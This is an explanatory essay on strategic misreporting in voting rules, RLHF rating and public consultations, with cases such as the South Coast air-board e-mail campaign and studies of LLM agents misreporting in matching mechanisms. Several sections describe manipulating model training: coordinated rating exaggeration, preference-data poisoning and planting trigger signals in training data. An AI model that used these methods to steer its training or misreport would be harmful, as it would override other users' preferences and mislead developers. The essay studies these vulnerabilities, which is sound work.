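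This gives organised groups a stronger reason to spread advice. A Boston parent who taught a neighbour to rank schools well might have lost a seat to that neighbour's child. The 60 people who want a lower setting have no reason to keep the method to themselves, because each new exaggerator among them moves the outcome closer to what they all want, until it reaches 0.3. The method is also easier to teach, because a contributor usually only needs to know which direction to exaggerate, while a Boston parent had to guess every year which schools would fill up.

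A reputation for honesty, which can help a student, never helps a contributor under the mean rule. If someone who wants a higher setting than the current outcome commits to an honest report instead of reporting 1, others who want a higher setting may raise their reports to compensate. At best, this restores the original outcome.

Exaggeration also hides information about contributors' preferences, whereas strategic choices in Boston revealed some information about families' preferences. A family that listed its second-favourite school first showed that it cared relatively little about the difference between that school and its favourite. Strategic contributors who want 0.6 and 0.9 both report 1, so the developer cannot tell them apart.

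A developer could still borrow the economists' method of looking for reports that are mistakes no matter what a person wants. In a large group, almost nobody gets their best result by reporting a number strictly between 0 and 1, so people who do are probably not taking full advantage of the rule. If such reports were common on one side of a question and rare on the other, this would suggest that the second side was exaggerating more. It would not be proof, because some people truly want 0 or 1.

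## A language model trained on ratings when one rater is strategic

A rater who picks the better of two answers can't exaggerate in a single choice, but can do so over many choices, by answering as if their preferences were stronger than they are or as if they cared about something that doesn't matter to them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one rater who does this can, in the worst case, destroy nearly all the benefit that honest ratings would have brought the group. The danger in practice depends on the number of raters and how the developer combines their ratings.

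### How choices become scores

Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a rater picks the higher-scoring of two answers 73% of the time when their scores differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. A developer trains a reward model by searching for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this fitting by maximum likelihood. If raters chose A over B in 75% of comparisons, the best-fitting difference between their scores is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1.

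The developer therefore infers how strongly a rater prefers something from how consistently they choose it. A rater who mildly prefers blunt answers might pick the blunter one in 73 of 100 comparisons. If they instead pick it all 100 times, the developer will conclude that they care about bluntness a great deal. The developer can't detect the exaggeration from any single choice, because an honest rater could have made any of them.

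A rater who already chooses the same way every time cannot exaggerate like this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of the users are well off and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students badly, but each choice counts the same, and the poorer students can't show how much more is at stake for them.

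### Two raters and two answers

In the model that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, each of *k* raters judges *n* pairs of answers that the developer selected. Every answer has measurable features, such as how detailed or how warm it is. Each rater gives each feature a weight, and an answer's value to the rater is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The size of the weights is limited. A strategic rater makes all their choices as if they had different weights. The developer estimates every rater's weights from their choices and picks the behaviour with the highest total value.

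Suppose Olga cares only about detail and Paul only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features. Answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. Paul is honest throughout.

| Olga's reported weights (detail, warmth) | Total for A | Total for B | Olga really gets | Paul really gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0 (honest) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3, 0 (stronger than the truth) | 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
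| 1, −1 (false dislike of warmth) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The last row is an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues. Olga doesn't mind warmth, but by pretending to dislike it she cancels Paul's support for A.

They show that the same trick works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that picks the behaviour under which the worst-off rater does best. Suppose Paul gives detail and warmth a weight of 0.5 each. If both raters are honest, A is worth 0.5 to each of them, while B is worth 0.75 to Olga and 0.375 to Paul, so the method picks A. If Olga pretends to dislike warmth, A appears to be worth nothing to her, so the method picks B, and she gains by appearing to be the worst-off rater under A.

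### One strategic rater against ten honest ones

The worst case involves a feature that no rater cares about. Suppose ten raters each give clarity a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh gives humour a weight of 1, the highest allowed. Answer A scores 0.99 on clarity and 0 on humour. Answer B is unclear and scores only 0.1 on humour, but it is full of bullet points and scores 0.995 on that feature. None of the eleven raters has an opinion about bullet points.

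With honest ratings, A wins by 0.99 to 0.1. But if the eleventh rater answers as if only bullet points mattered, B appears to be worth 0.995 to them and wins. The true total falls from 0.99 to 0.1, a loss of about 90%. The loss approaches 100% as B's humour score approaches zero, because the strategic rater will misreport for even a tiny gain. This is what Kleine Buening and colleagues mean when they say that one strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

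The eleventh rater wins because the other ten report only a tenth of the weight they could. If each of them gave clarity a weight of 1, A would win by 9.9 to 0.995. As under the mean rule, people with mild preferences are vulnerable to a strategic rater when they report honestly.

The size of the loss also depends on whether welfare is the sum or the average of the raters' values. Kleine Buening and colleagues define it as the average but use the sum in this proof. The loss in the example is only 0.08 per rater, and the loss per rater cannot be large when there are many raters. Suppose that no rater can report an answer as worth less than −1 or more than 1. One rater's report can then favor B over A by at most 2, so it can make B win only if the others prefer A by at most 2 in total. The strategic rater does not lose by misreporting, so the group loses at most 2 in total, or 2/*k* per rater.

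In a group of 1,000, one strategic rater can therefore lower average welfare by no more than 0.002. This can be most of the group's potential gain only if that gain is very small. If the best behaviour is worth 0.5 to the average rater, the loss is at most 0.4% of that value. These limits assume that the developer estimates everyone's reported weights accurately and enforces the maximum. The limits grow in proportion to the number of people who misreport in the same direction, so 100 strategic raters out of 1,000 could lower average welfare by up to 0.2.

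### The price of ruling out manipulation

A developer might prefer a method under which raters never gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method leaves average welfare at least (*k* − 1)/*k* below the best attainable, where *k* is the number of raters and a rater's favourite answer is worth 1. With ten raters, the shortfall is at least 0.9.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which applies to votes among three or more options. If voters may rank the options in any order and any option can win, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, which always picks one particular voter's favourite. Suppose the dictator's favourite is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to the other nine raters, while another answer is worth 0.99 to all ten. The dictatorship gives an average of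 about 0.1, while the other answer would give 0.99.

Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help if each of the ten has a different favourite that the others dislike, and all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. Whoever wins the lottery picks their favourite, and the average is again about 0.1. The remaining strategyproof rules choose between two options fixed in advance, or use a lottery to decide which of these rules to apply. They fail when nobody likes either of the two options.

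This theorem doesn't apply to the median rule on a single scale, because the scale limits the orders in which people can rank the options. The theorem also describes the worst case rather than a typical one. In four sets of real human choices, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that a strategyproof method based on random selection lost only a limited part of the attainable welfare.

As the number of raters grows, one strategic rater can do less damage, but the worst-case loss from using a strategyproof method rises from half of the attainable welfare with two raters to almost all of it with a thousand. A developer with thousands of raters therefore has little reason to risk that loss to stop a single strategic one. This reasoning does not apply when many raters exaggerate in the same direction.

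### Taking the median of the raters' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that comes close to being strategyproof under an extra assumption. They call it Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimates it uses. It works as follows:

1. The developer estimates each rater's weights separately, along with the range of weights that would fit their choices reasonably well.
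2. For every feature, the developer takes the median of the raters' weights. Because each rater's weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
3. The developer picks the behaviour that would do best if the true medians were the least favourable ones in that range.

The extra assumption is that the developer can adjust every feature without affecting the others. Under the model, a rater wants either as much or as little of each feature as possible. The method therefore turns each feature all the way up if its median weight is positive and all the way down if it is negative. As with the median rule on a scale, exaggerating gains a rater nothing, and reporting a weight of the opposite sign could only hurt them. If more detail always meant less warmth, this reasoning would fail, as it did for the median rule in the Karlsruhe experiment with three projects.

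The method is only approximately strategyproof because the developer has to infer the weights from a limited number of choices. A rater with a weight of 0.1 could by chance look like someone with a weight of −0.05. Exaggerating makes that mistake less likely, so raters still have a small incentive to exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this exaggeration doesn't weaken their guarantee, because it only helps the method get the direction right.

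If there are *d* features, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is proportional to

√(*d*/*n*),

and the group's loss compared with the best behaviour is at most proportional to

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*).

Both guarantees also require comparisons that vary the features enough to reveal what raters think of them. Quadrupling the number of judgements per rater halves the incentive to misreport. Quadrupling the number of raters halves the first part of the loss but quadruples the second, unless each rater also makes 16 times as many judgements. The developer would then need 64 times as many judgements in total.

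The first part of the loss shrinks only if the median of the raters' weights approaches their mean as the group grows. This happens when the weights are spread evenly around the mean, but not when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. Suppose 60 raters give bluntness a weight of 0.1 and 40 give it −0.9. The mean is −0.3 and the median is 0.1, and adding more raters in the same proportions changes neither. The median method makes the chatbot blunt, although a gentle one would be better for the group as a whole.

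Averaging the weights would protect this minority only while enough of the majority is honest. In the table, strategic raters report a weight of 1 or −1.

| Who is strategic | Mean weight | Chatbot under averaging | Chatbot under the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | −0.30 | Gentle | Blunt |
| Only the 40 | −0.34 | Gentle | Blunt |
| Everyone | 0.20 | Blunt | Blunt |
| Only the 60 | 0.24 | Blunt | Blunt |

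Each member of the minority can add only 0.1 to the strength of their report, while each member of the majority can add 0.9. If the 40 people in the minority are honest, 34 strategic members of the majority are enough to make the chatbot blunt. If everyone exaggerates, all reports are equally strong, and averaging them becomes a majority vote. A minority loses its protection gradually on a scale where people want settings in between, but here it loses that protection all at once.

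### Whether ordinary training is as easy to manipulate

The two methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues prove can be manipulated both try to account for differences between raters. Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's choices. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, this limits what a strategic rater can achieve. They show that the trained model depends only on the share of raters who chose each answer to each question. On average, its effect on people's welfare is the same as if the developer picked a rater at random for each question and gave that rater's choice.

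Under this rule, a rater can't do better than always choosing the answer they prefer. Pretending to care about bullet points would only make them choose answers they like less on some questions. They can still exaggerate, but only by being more consistent. A rater who would honestly choose A 73% of the time can choose it every time, which raises A's share by 0.27 percentage points in a pool of 100 raters. Raters with weak preferences can exaggerate the most in this way.

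Siththaranjan and colleagues' result is less reassuring. They prove that ordinary training ranks answers as a Borda count would, so raters can sometimes gain by misreporting, depending on how the developer uses the scores. In the earlier Borda example, A's supporters falsely put B last, which in pairwise ratings means choosing C over B. If the chatbot gives different answers in proportion to raters' choices, those false choices make it give C more often, which A's supporters don't want. But if it gives only the top-scoring answer, C never appears, and the false choices help A without this drawback.

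Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the chatbot answers in proportion, and that each question is as common in training as it is among users. Developers train chatbots to favour high-scoring answers, which is closer to always choosing the top one. Ordinary training is therefore probably harder to manipulate than the methods that estimate each rater's weights, but not immune.

This resistance puts minorities at a disadvantage, because pooled choices leave out the strength of preference that a method would need to protect them. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their model to the choices of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, pooled training left some of them worse off than if the chatbot had picked answers at random. People's results also became more unequal when the researchers made everyone's choices more consistent, much as exaggeration by everyone would.

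### Why screening raters may not help

Developers usually check raters' work by comparing their choices with those of experts, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which also proposes checking whether each rater chooses consistently. These checks can catch raters who are tired or don't know the subject, but they are less suited to catching exaggeration. An expert can't tell whether a rater truly likes blunt answers, and a rater who always picks the blunter answer will pass a consistency check more easily than an honest one who wavers.

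Honest raters are often inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores, from 0 to 100, that the same person gave to two very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs in PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings, and in 36% of them in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

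Removing inconsistent raters also changes whose views count. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. They don't know whether removing these raters would produce a better model, but it would clearly produce a stricter one. A developer who screened this way would give more influence to people with settled opinions and to people who had learned to appear to have them.

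Demographic traits, political views and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer can't identify these raters in advance. Consistent raters also weren't necessarily strategic, and many probably just had clearer views about harm.

Paid raters have less reason to exaggerate than users do, because they get paid however the chatbot turns out, while users are affected by the result. Developers usually know little about their users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to filter or weight unvetted users' choices by quality. A user who exaggerates but reads carefully and chooses consistently might still look like a good rater.

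### How far a small share of ratings can move a model

Recent experiments have measured the effects of errors in the training data, although none of those below asked raters to pursue their own preferences strategically. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of comparisons. Swapping 16% of them halved the average gap between the two answers' scores in a small model, while a larger model required 33%. The damage was hard to notice because, with 10% swapped, the small model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

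Random errors partly cancel out, while people who exaggerate on the same side all push in one direction. Wu's other experiment is a better guide because it varied which comparisons were swapped. Swapping the 30% with the clearest preferences left the reward models largely intact, but swapping the 30% that were closest calls nearly destroyed what they had learned. Exaggeration mainly affects close calls, since someone with a clear preference would have made the same choice anyway. The comparison isn't exact, because Wu's swaps reversed people's preferences and exaggeration overstates them.

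Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested deliberate tampering in *PoisonBench* by altering part of the preference data for 22 language models. The effect grew log-linearly with the altered share (a straight line when one of the two is on a logarithmic scale), and larger models were not always more resistant. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) also reports measurable changes in a model's behaviour from a few hundred pieces of user feedback, even when ordinary feedback diluted them. These effects are probably larger than the same number of users would cause by overstating their tastes, because someone trying to change a model in a particular way can choose what to give feedback on.

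The smallest number comes from a ranking of models, not from training. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 2 particular votes out of 57,477 changed which model came first. In MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The two leading models on Chatbot Arena were versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, so removing the two votes swapped their order while barely changing their scores. A few exaggerating raters could have a similarly large effect on a chatbot if two behaviours were almost tied and the developer adopted only the winner.

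## Organised groups: an air-quality vote and coordinated contributors

One person among a million contributors can move the mean by at most a millionth of the scale. A group that sends in 5% of the reports can move it by up to 0.05, or by 0.02 if each member exaggerates by 0.4.

Suppose a shift across the whole scale would be worth $1,000 to each contributor. Someone who exaggerates alone by 0.4 gains about 0.04 cents. If 50,000 people do it, each gains $20 and the group gains $1 million. But someone who wants the same result and reports honestly gains almost exactly the same $20, so no single member has much reason to exaggerate.

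### Why small groups organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is about this problem. Each member of a group bears the full burden of their own effort but shares the benefit with everyone on the same side, including people who did nothing. A member will act alone only if their own part of the benefit outweighs that burden. That can easily happen in a small group where each member has a lot at stake, but almost never in a large group where each has a little.

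A rule might cost five companies $10 million each and save ten million households $5 each, so that both sides have $50 million at stake. A $200,000 campaign that raises a side's chance of winning by five percentage points would be worth 25 cents to each household but $500,000 to each company, so any one company could pay for it alone and still come out ahead.

Olson added that members of a small group notice who isn't helping, while a large group usually has to compel its members or offer them something that outsiders don't get. Boston's West Zone Parents Group fits this account because it told its members which schools were filling up.

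*Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) points out that later research was more optimistic about large groups. One idea is that collective action needs a critical mass to start, a "minimum number of people or money", as quoted in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025).

Exaggerating under the mean rule is easy, since reporting 1 takes no longer than reporting 0.6. Most of the work is in finding people who agree, telling them which way to report and persuading them that exaggerating is acceptable. A single organiser with enough at stake can take on all of this work, leaving members only a form to fill in.

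### The South Coast vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board considered two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, starting at $100 for furnaces and $50 for water heaters, and set sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new asthma cases. Millions of people would have shared the benefits, while gas companies, appliance makers, installers and households would have borne the costs.

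The board usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item. This time it received more than 20,000 e-mails opposing the rules, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). They came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that sells software for advocacy campaigns and advertises its use of AI. On 6 June, the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

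Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database, which works out at roughly one e-mail for every 25 people. Klink did not answer when the newspaper asked who had paid. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. That connection doesn't establish that Sempra paid for the e-mails.

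The district's staff grew suspicious and wrote to about 175 of the people named as senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three unaware senders raise a serious question about how the campaign collected consent, but they are too few to estimate how common the problem was. Even if the five who answered were a random sample, their answers would be consistent with anything from about 15% to 95% of all senders being unaware. They may well not be, because people who are surprised by such a letter might be more likely to answer it. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), nevertheless described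 all the comments as fake.

Clevinger told the newspaper that CiviClick had not used AI to write the letters in this campaign, though other clients were using that tool. He suggested that the three people might have forgotten, since nearly a year had passed. He cited confidentiality agreements and would not explain how the company had generated the comments or chosen whom to contact. His denial is therefore hard to check, but nobody has published evidence that contradicts it.

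### Whether the e-mails changed the result

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the e-mails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink went further in a sponsored interview, saying that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but Klink is a consultant who sells campaigns and has an obvious reason to say so. Wilkins quotes the interview in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*.

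Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* also reports several other pressures on the board that its title doesn't mention. The top federal prosecutor in the region had warned the board that he would go to court to challenge any penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting, in person or online, and many of the opponents worried about cost. Klink also claimed that almost 40 local governments had opposed the rules.

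The vote would have gone the other way if two members had changed sides, so even a modest influence on the board could have mattered. But no one has shown which members, if any, would have voted differently without the e-mails.

### What happened afterwards

Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release on CleanTechnica. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, supported the rules. The district is considering a system that would require every commenter to verify that they are human.

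The officials' letter also covered a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators planned to phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The Bay Area Council, a business association, paid for at least 85 e-mails sent to the regional air district through another software company. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written the letters sent in their names. The association denied using AI. District staff later recommended delaying the rule by a year.

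The oil company Chevron gave the association about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, during the campaign (Green, 2026, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*). That is about five cents for each affected home, too little for any household to organise over. Neither Chevron nor the association explained what the payment was for. Chevron may have cared more about its refinery than about water heaters, since the association wanted the district to do more economic studies before passing any future rule.

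California's legislature responded with Senate Bill 1159, which its author introduced the day after the Los Angeles Times story appeared. It passed the Assembly 74 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor approved it on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI to help with their own comments, as long as they don't send many more than an ordinary person would.

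CiviClick supports the law and says it already complies, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). If Clevinger's account is right, the new prohibition would not have applied to the South Coast campaign, because it covers only false representations made with AI. It also does not stop an organiser from persuading 20,000 real people to write.

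### Adding voices and exaggerating

The South Coast campaign added comments, whereas exaggeration changes what an existing contributor reports without changing the number of reports. Even if all 20,000 senders had agreed to their letters and sincerely opposed the rules, the campaign would still have made opposition look far more common than it was among the comments of a normal month.

The median rule stops only one of these methods. In the earlier group, 60 people want a setting of 0.3 and 40 want 0.8. The table shows what an organiser who sides with the 40 can achieve with 21 people.

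| What the organiser does | Mean rule | Median rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Persuades 21 of the 40 to report 1 | 0.54 | 0.3 |
| Brings in 21 new people who sincerely want 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Sends 21 reports of 1 under other people's names | 0.59 | 0.8 |

Exaggeration does not change the median, but 21 new reports turn the minority into a majority and move the median to 0.8. The mean moves by less than 0.1 in every row. A strategyproof rule removes participants' incentive to misreport, but it does not control who participates. When the two sides are close in size, added reports can shift its result much more than they shift the mean.

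An organiser can bring in extra contributors only where anyone can take part. Anyone could write to the South Coast board, and the 20,000 senders were about one in 850 of the district's residents. If the district had instead asked 1,000 randomly chosen residents, only about one of them would have been a sender. A chatbot's thumbs-up button is similarly open, since any user can press it. A consultation is much harder to flood when the people running it choose the participants.

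The comparison with a shared model has limits. Board members read or skimmed the comments before voting yes or no, and could discount letters that looked alike. When a developer feeds ratings directly into training, nobody makes that kind of judgement unless the developer adds a step for it.

### Why a limit on each person does not limit a group

A developer worried about manipulation might limit each contributor's influence. The mean rule already does this, but *k* people acting together can move the outcome *k* times as far as one person.

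Differential privacy is a stricter kind of limit. It is a mathematical guarantee, designed to protect personal data, that adding or changing one person's data will barely alter the result. In its simplest form, it requires that for any two sets of data that differ in one person's entry, and for any possible result,

probability with one set ≤ e^ε × probability with the other.

ε (epsilon) sets how much each person can affect the result, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. Developers meet the requirement by adding random noise to their calculations. McSherry and Talwar (2008), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, pointed out that the limit also weakens the incentive to lie, because people gain little by misreporting when they can hardly affect the result.

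The limit loosens quickly for groups. Changing the data of *k* people is the same as changing one person's data at a time, *k* times, and each change can multiply the probability by up to e^ε. A group of *k* therefore has an allowance of *k*ε. The table shows this for an ε of 0.01.

| People acting together | Most they can multiply the probability of a result by |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.11 |
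| 100 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 |

Suppose a result would have a 1% chance if everyone were honest. One person can raise that chance to at most 1.01%, and 100 people can raise it to at most 2.7%. For 1,000 people, the calculated limit is far above 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits their influence on the result. McSherry and Talwar describe such methods as "automatically resilient to coalitions", which is right for groups much smaller than 1/ε, which is 100 people in this example.

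The noise doesn't cancel a group's effect either. If a developer averages 10,000 reports with an ε of 0.1, a standard method adds noise of about 0.001 in either direction. One person can move the mean by at most 0.0001, which is too small to distinguish from the noise. A group of 500 can move it by up to 0.05, fifty times the size of the noise. The noise is as likely to raise the result as to lower it, so on average it doesn't reduce the group's effect.

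Adjusting ε cannot fix this without defeating the purpose of asking contributors, because a method that hid what 5% of them reported would hide it whether they were exaggerating or telling the truth. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) makes the same point about trained models, which may be robust to any one person's manipulation and still respond strongly to a group. It adds that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

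### Planting a signal in the training data

Computer scientists call this kind of coordination algorithmic collective action. Hardt, Mazumdar, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic set out the theory in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). A group controls a fraction α of a company's training data, and its members agree to alter their data in the same way. Their critical mass is the smallest α that achieves their goal.

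Hardt and colleagues' main example is a job platform that predicts people's skills from their résumés. Members of an organised group insert an unusual character into their résumés at regular intervals and all list the same skill. The model learns to associate the character with the skill, and afterwards anyone who inserts it has a good chance of getting that label. Hardt and colleagues tested this on a language model trained on tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés, and concluded that groups making up a very small fraction of the data could have significant control.

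Such a small group can succeed because almost no one else's résumé contains the character. Suppose 100 people in 10,000 use it and one other résumé contains it by chance. The group is only 1% of the population but supplies 99% of what the model learns about that character. Under the mean rule, the same group's reports are averaged with everyone else's and can move the outcome by at most 0.01.

But the effect is narrow. Someone whose résumé doesn't contain the character gets much the same prediction as before. A group could use this method to make a chatbot behave oddly when a certain phrase appears, but it would have to outweigh other people's data to change how blunt the chatbot is with everyone. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) likewise notes that targeting a specific set of users can be more effective than trying to change outcomes broadly.

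Hardt and colleagues also calculated how strongly a group must act to steer a whole model. Training proceeds in small steps, and each step applies the average of the adjustments computed from the individual examples. To take control, a group that makes up a share α of contributors must first cancel everyone else's adjustments. Each member's adjustment must therefore be (1 − α)/α times as large as the average outsider's, in the opposite direction. That is 9 times as large for a group of 10% and 19 times for a group of 5%. The members must then add a further adjustment towards the model they want.

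Solanki and colleagues asked what happens when the company trains with differential privacy. The usual method caps how hard any one example can push, a step called clipping, and then adds noise. They prove that, with high probability,

remaining distance ≤ (1 − η*B*)^*T* × starting distance + noise penalty,

where the distance is between the current model and the one the group wants, *T* is the number of training steps and η is the size of each step. *B* grows with the group's share and with the cap. A larger group therefore closes the distance faster, and it generally suffers less from the noise as well. The proof gives the group every advantage, since it assumes that members can watch the model and adapt their data at each step. Ordinary users can do neither.

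In experiments by Solanki and colleagues, the group planted a signal in the data. The signal was a small dash every 20 words on résumés, a faint grid or a patch of altered pixels in one corner on photographs and handwritten digits, and a fixed change to one entry on a bank's customer records. The researchers trained models with allowances from ε = 15 down to ε = 1 and looked for the smallest group that succeeded almost every time. On all four kinds of data, a stricter limit on individuals required a larger group.

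So a limit on each person raises the number of people an organiser must recruit, but it doesn't cap what a large enough group can do. It also makes the company's model less accurate. In these experiments, a company could not prevent a sizeable group from having significant influence without making its model uncompetitive. Solanki and colleagues add that a company could use privacy as a pretext for weakening users who organise against it, though they found no evidence that any company has done so.

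These models sorted inputs into categories, and none learned from people's ratings of chatbot answers. Solanki and colleagues leave open whether groups would do best to alter a chatbot's initial training text, its later training examples or its preference data. The critical shares found for résumés and photographs are therefore a poor guide to how many raters it would take to change a chatbot's manner.

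### Rival groups

Most of this research considers one group facing a passive population, but on a real platform several groups may be active at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* gives the example of a music service where one group tries to win new listeners for artist A while another tries to take listeners away from artist B.

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents the first theory of several groups planting signals in the same model. Each group's success depends on the sizes of all the groups and on how closely their goals agree. Rivals don't announce their plans, so *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on a group's success that the group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others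 are doing. The limits held for models trained on artificial data and on US census data.

Groups can all succeed if they plant different signals, because each signal affects a different part of the data, but not if they want different settings of the same default. If 5% of contributors raise their reports by 0.4 and another 3% lower theirs by 0.4, the mean rises by 0.008, the same as if only 2% had organised to raise theirs. This rivalry protects people who aren't organised only if the two sides are about equally strong, and Olson's argument gives a reason to expect that they often won't be.

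### Minorities that organise

Organisation can also help a small minority that cares a great deal about one feature. Blind people who listen to a chatbot's answers through a screen reader, for example, might care far more about answer length than most users do. They may already have associations and mailing lists, while nobody organises people who mildly prefer longer answers.

Such groups don't need a corporate sponsor. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* points to collective action by artists, gig workers and contract workers, who often have insecure jobs and little individual bargaining power. Money still helps, since a sponsor can pay a firm to contact half a million people, which a volunteer group usually can't afford. AI tools that advise individuals on what to report may reduce the need for an organiser on either side.

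A minority that wants a setting at the end of the scale cannot exaggerate its preference, but it can organise more of its members to take part. Suppose that 20% of users want a setting of 1 and 80% want 0.3, and that a quarter of each group responds to a survey. The mean response is 0.44. If the minority doubles its response rate to a half, the mean rises to 0.53, even though every report is honest. If the majority then doubles its response rate too, the mean falls back to 0.44.

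## AI tools that choose a person's report

An AI assistant can do for one person much of what an organiser does for a group. A user who finds a chatbot too gentle could ask an assistant how to answer the developer's questionnaire, or have it send in the answers. Under the mean rule, the assistant needs only to estimate whether the outcome is likely to fall above or below the user's preferred setting. In a large group, the best report is then almost always 0 or 1.

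If skilled and well-off people get this help first, or get better help, they will pull further ahead of contributors who report sincerely. The gap will close if everyone gets it, because any assistant can work out how to exaggerate under the mean rule. Going from one-sided to universal exaggeration moves the outcome from 0.32 to 0.40 in the earlier group of 60 and 40 people, and from 0.365 to 0.50 in the group where 45 people want 0.3, ten want 0.5 and 45 want 0.7.

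Closing the gap does not fully reverse the losses. Honest reports in the first group would average 0.50, so when everyone exaggerates, the 40 recover less than half of what they lost. A minority that wants a setting of 1 recovers nothing, because its members already send the highest report an assistant could recommend.

An assistant with many users could also coordinate them. In the earlier group where 90 people want 0.2 and ten want 0.9, the 90 overshoot if they all report 0. A company that advised all 90 could calculate that each should report about 0.12 to bring the outcome to 0.2. Without a shared adviser, they would have to find that number by trial and error.

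### How often AI agents misreport

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, gave language models the kind of choice Boston's parents faced. They used GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning switched off, and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which newer models have since surpassed.

In each trial, five agents applied for five places, each with room for one applicant. Every agent had a true ranking of the places and aimed to get the highest-ranked place it could. It knew the rule, the other agents' true rankings and how each place ranked the applicants. It then submitted a ranking, which did not have to be its true one. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of model, rule, set of preferences and setting (jobs, high schools or nurseries).

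The table compares how often agents submitted their true ranking with how often people did so in earlier experiments. The figures for the first two rules come from the same two sets of preferences. The comparison for random order is rougher, because the people in those experiments had different instructions.

| Rule | Strategyproof? | AI agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deferred acceptance, Boston's new rule | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
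| Adjusted deferred acceptance, which cancels some priorities that hurt others without helping their holder | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random order, in which applicants take turns to choose | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

Under Boston's old rule, agents misreported far more often than under any other. The agents that misreported often got a better place than they would have if all five had been honest. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an agent's own misreport, because others were misreporting in the same trials. Still, it suggests that the agents understood what the rule rewarded.

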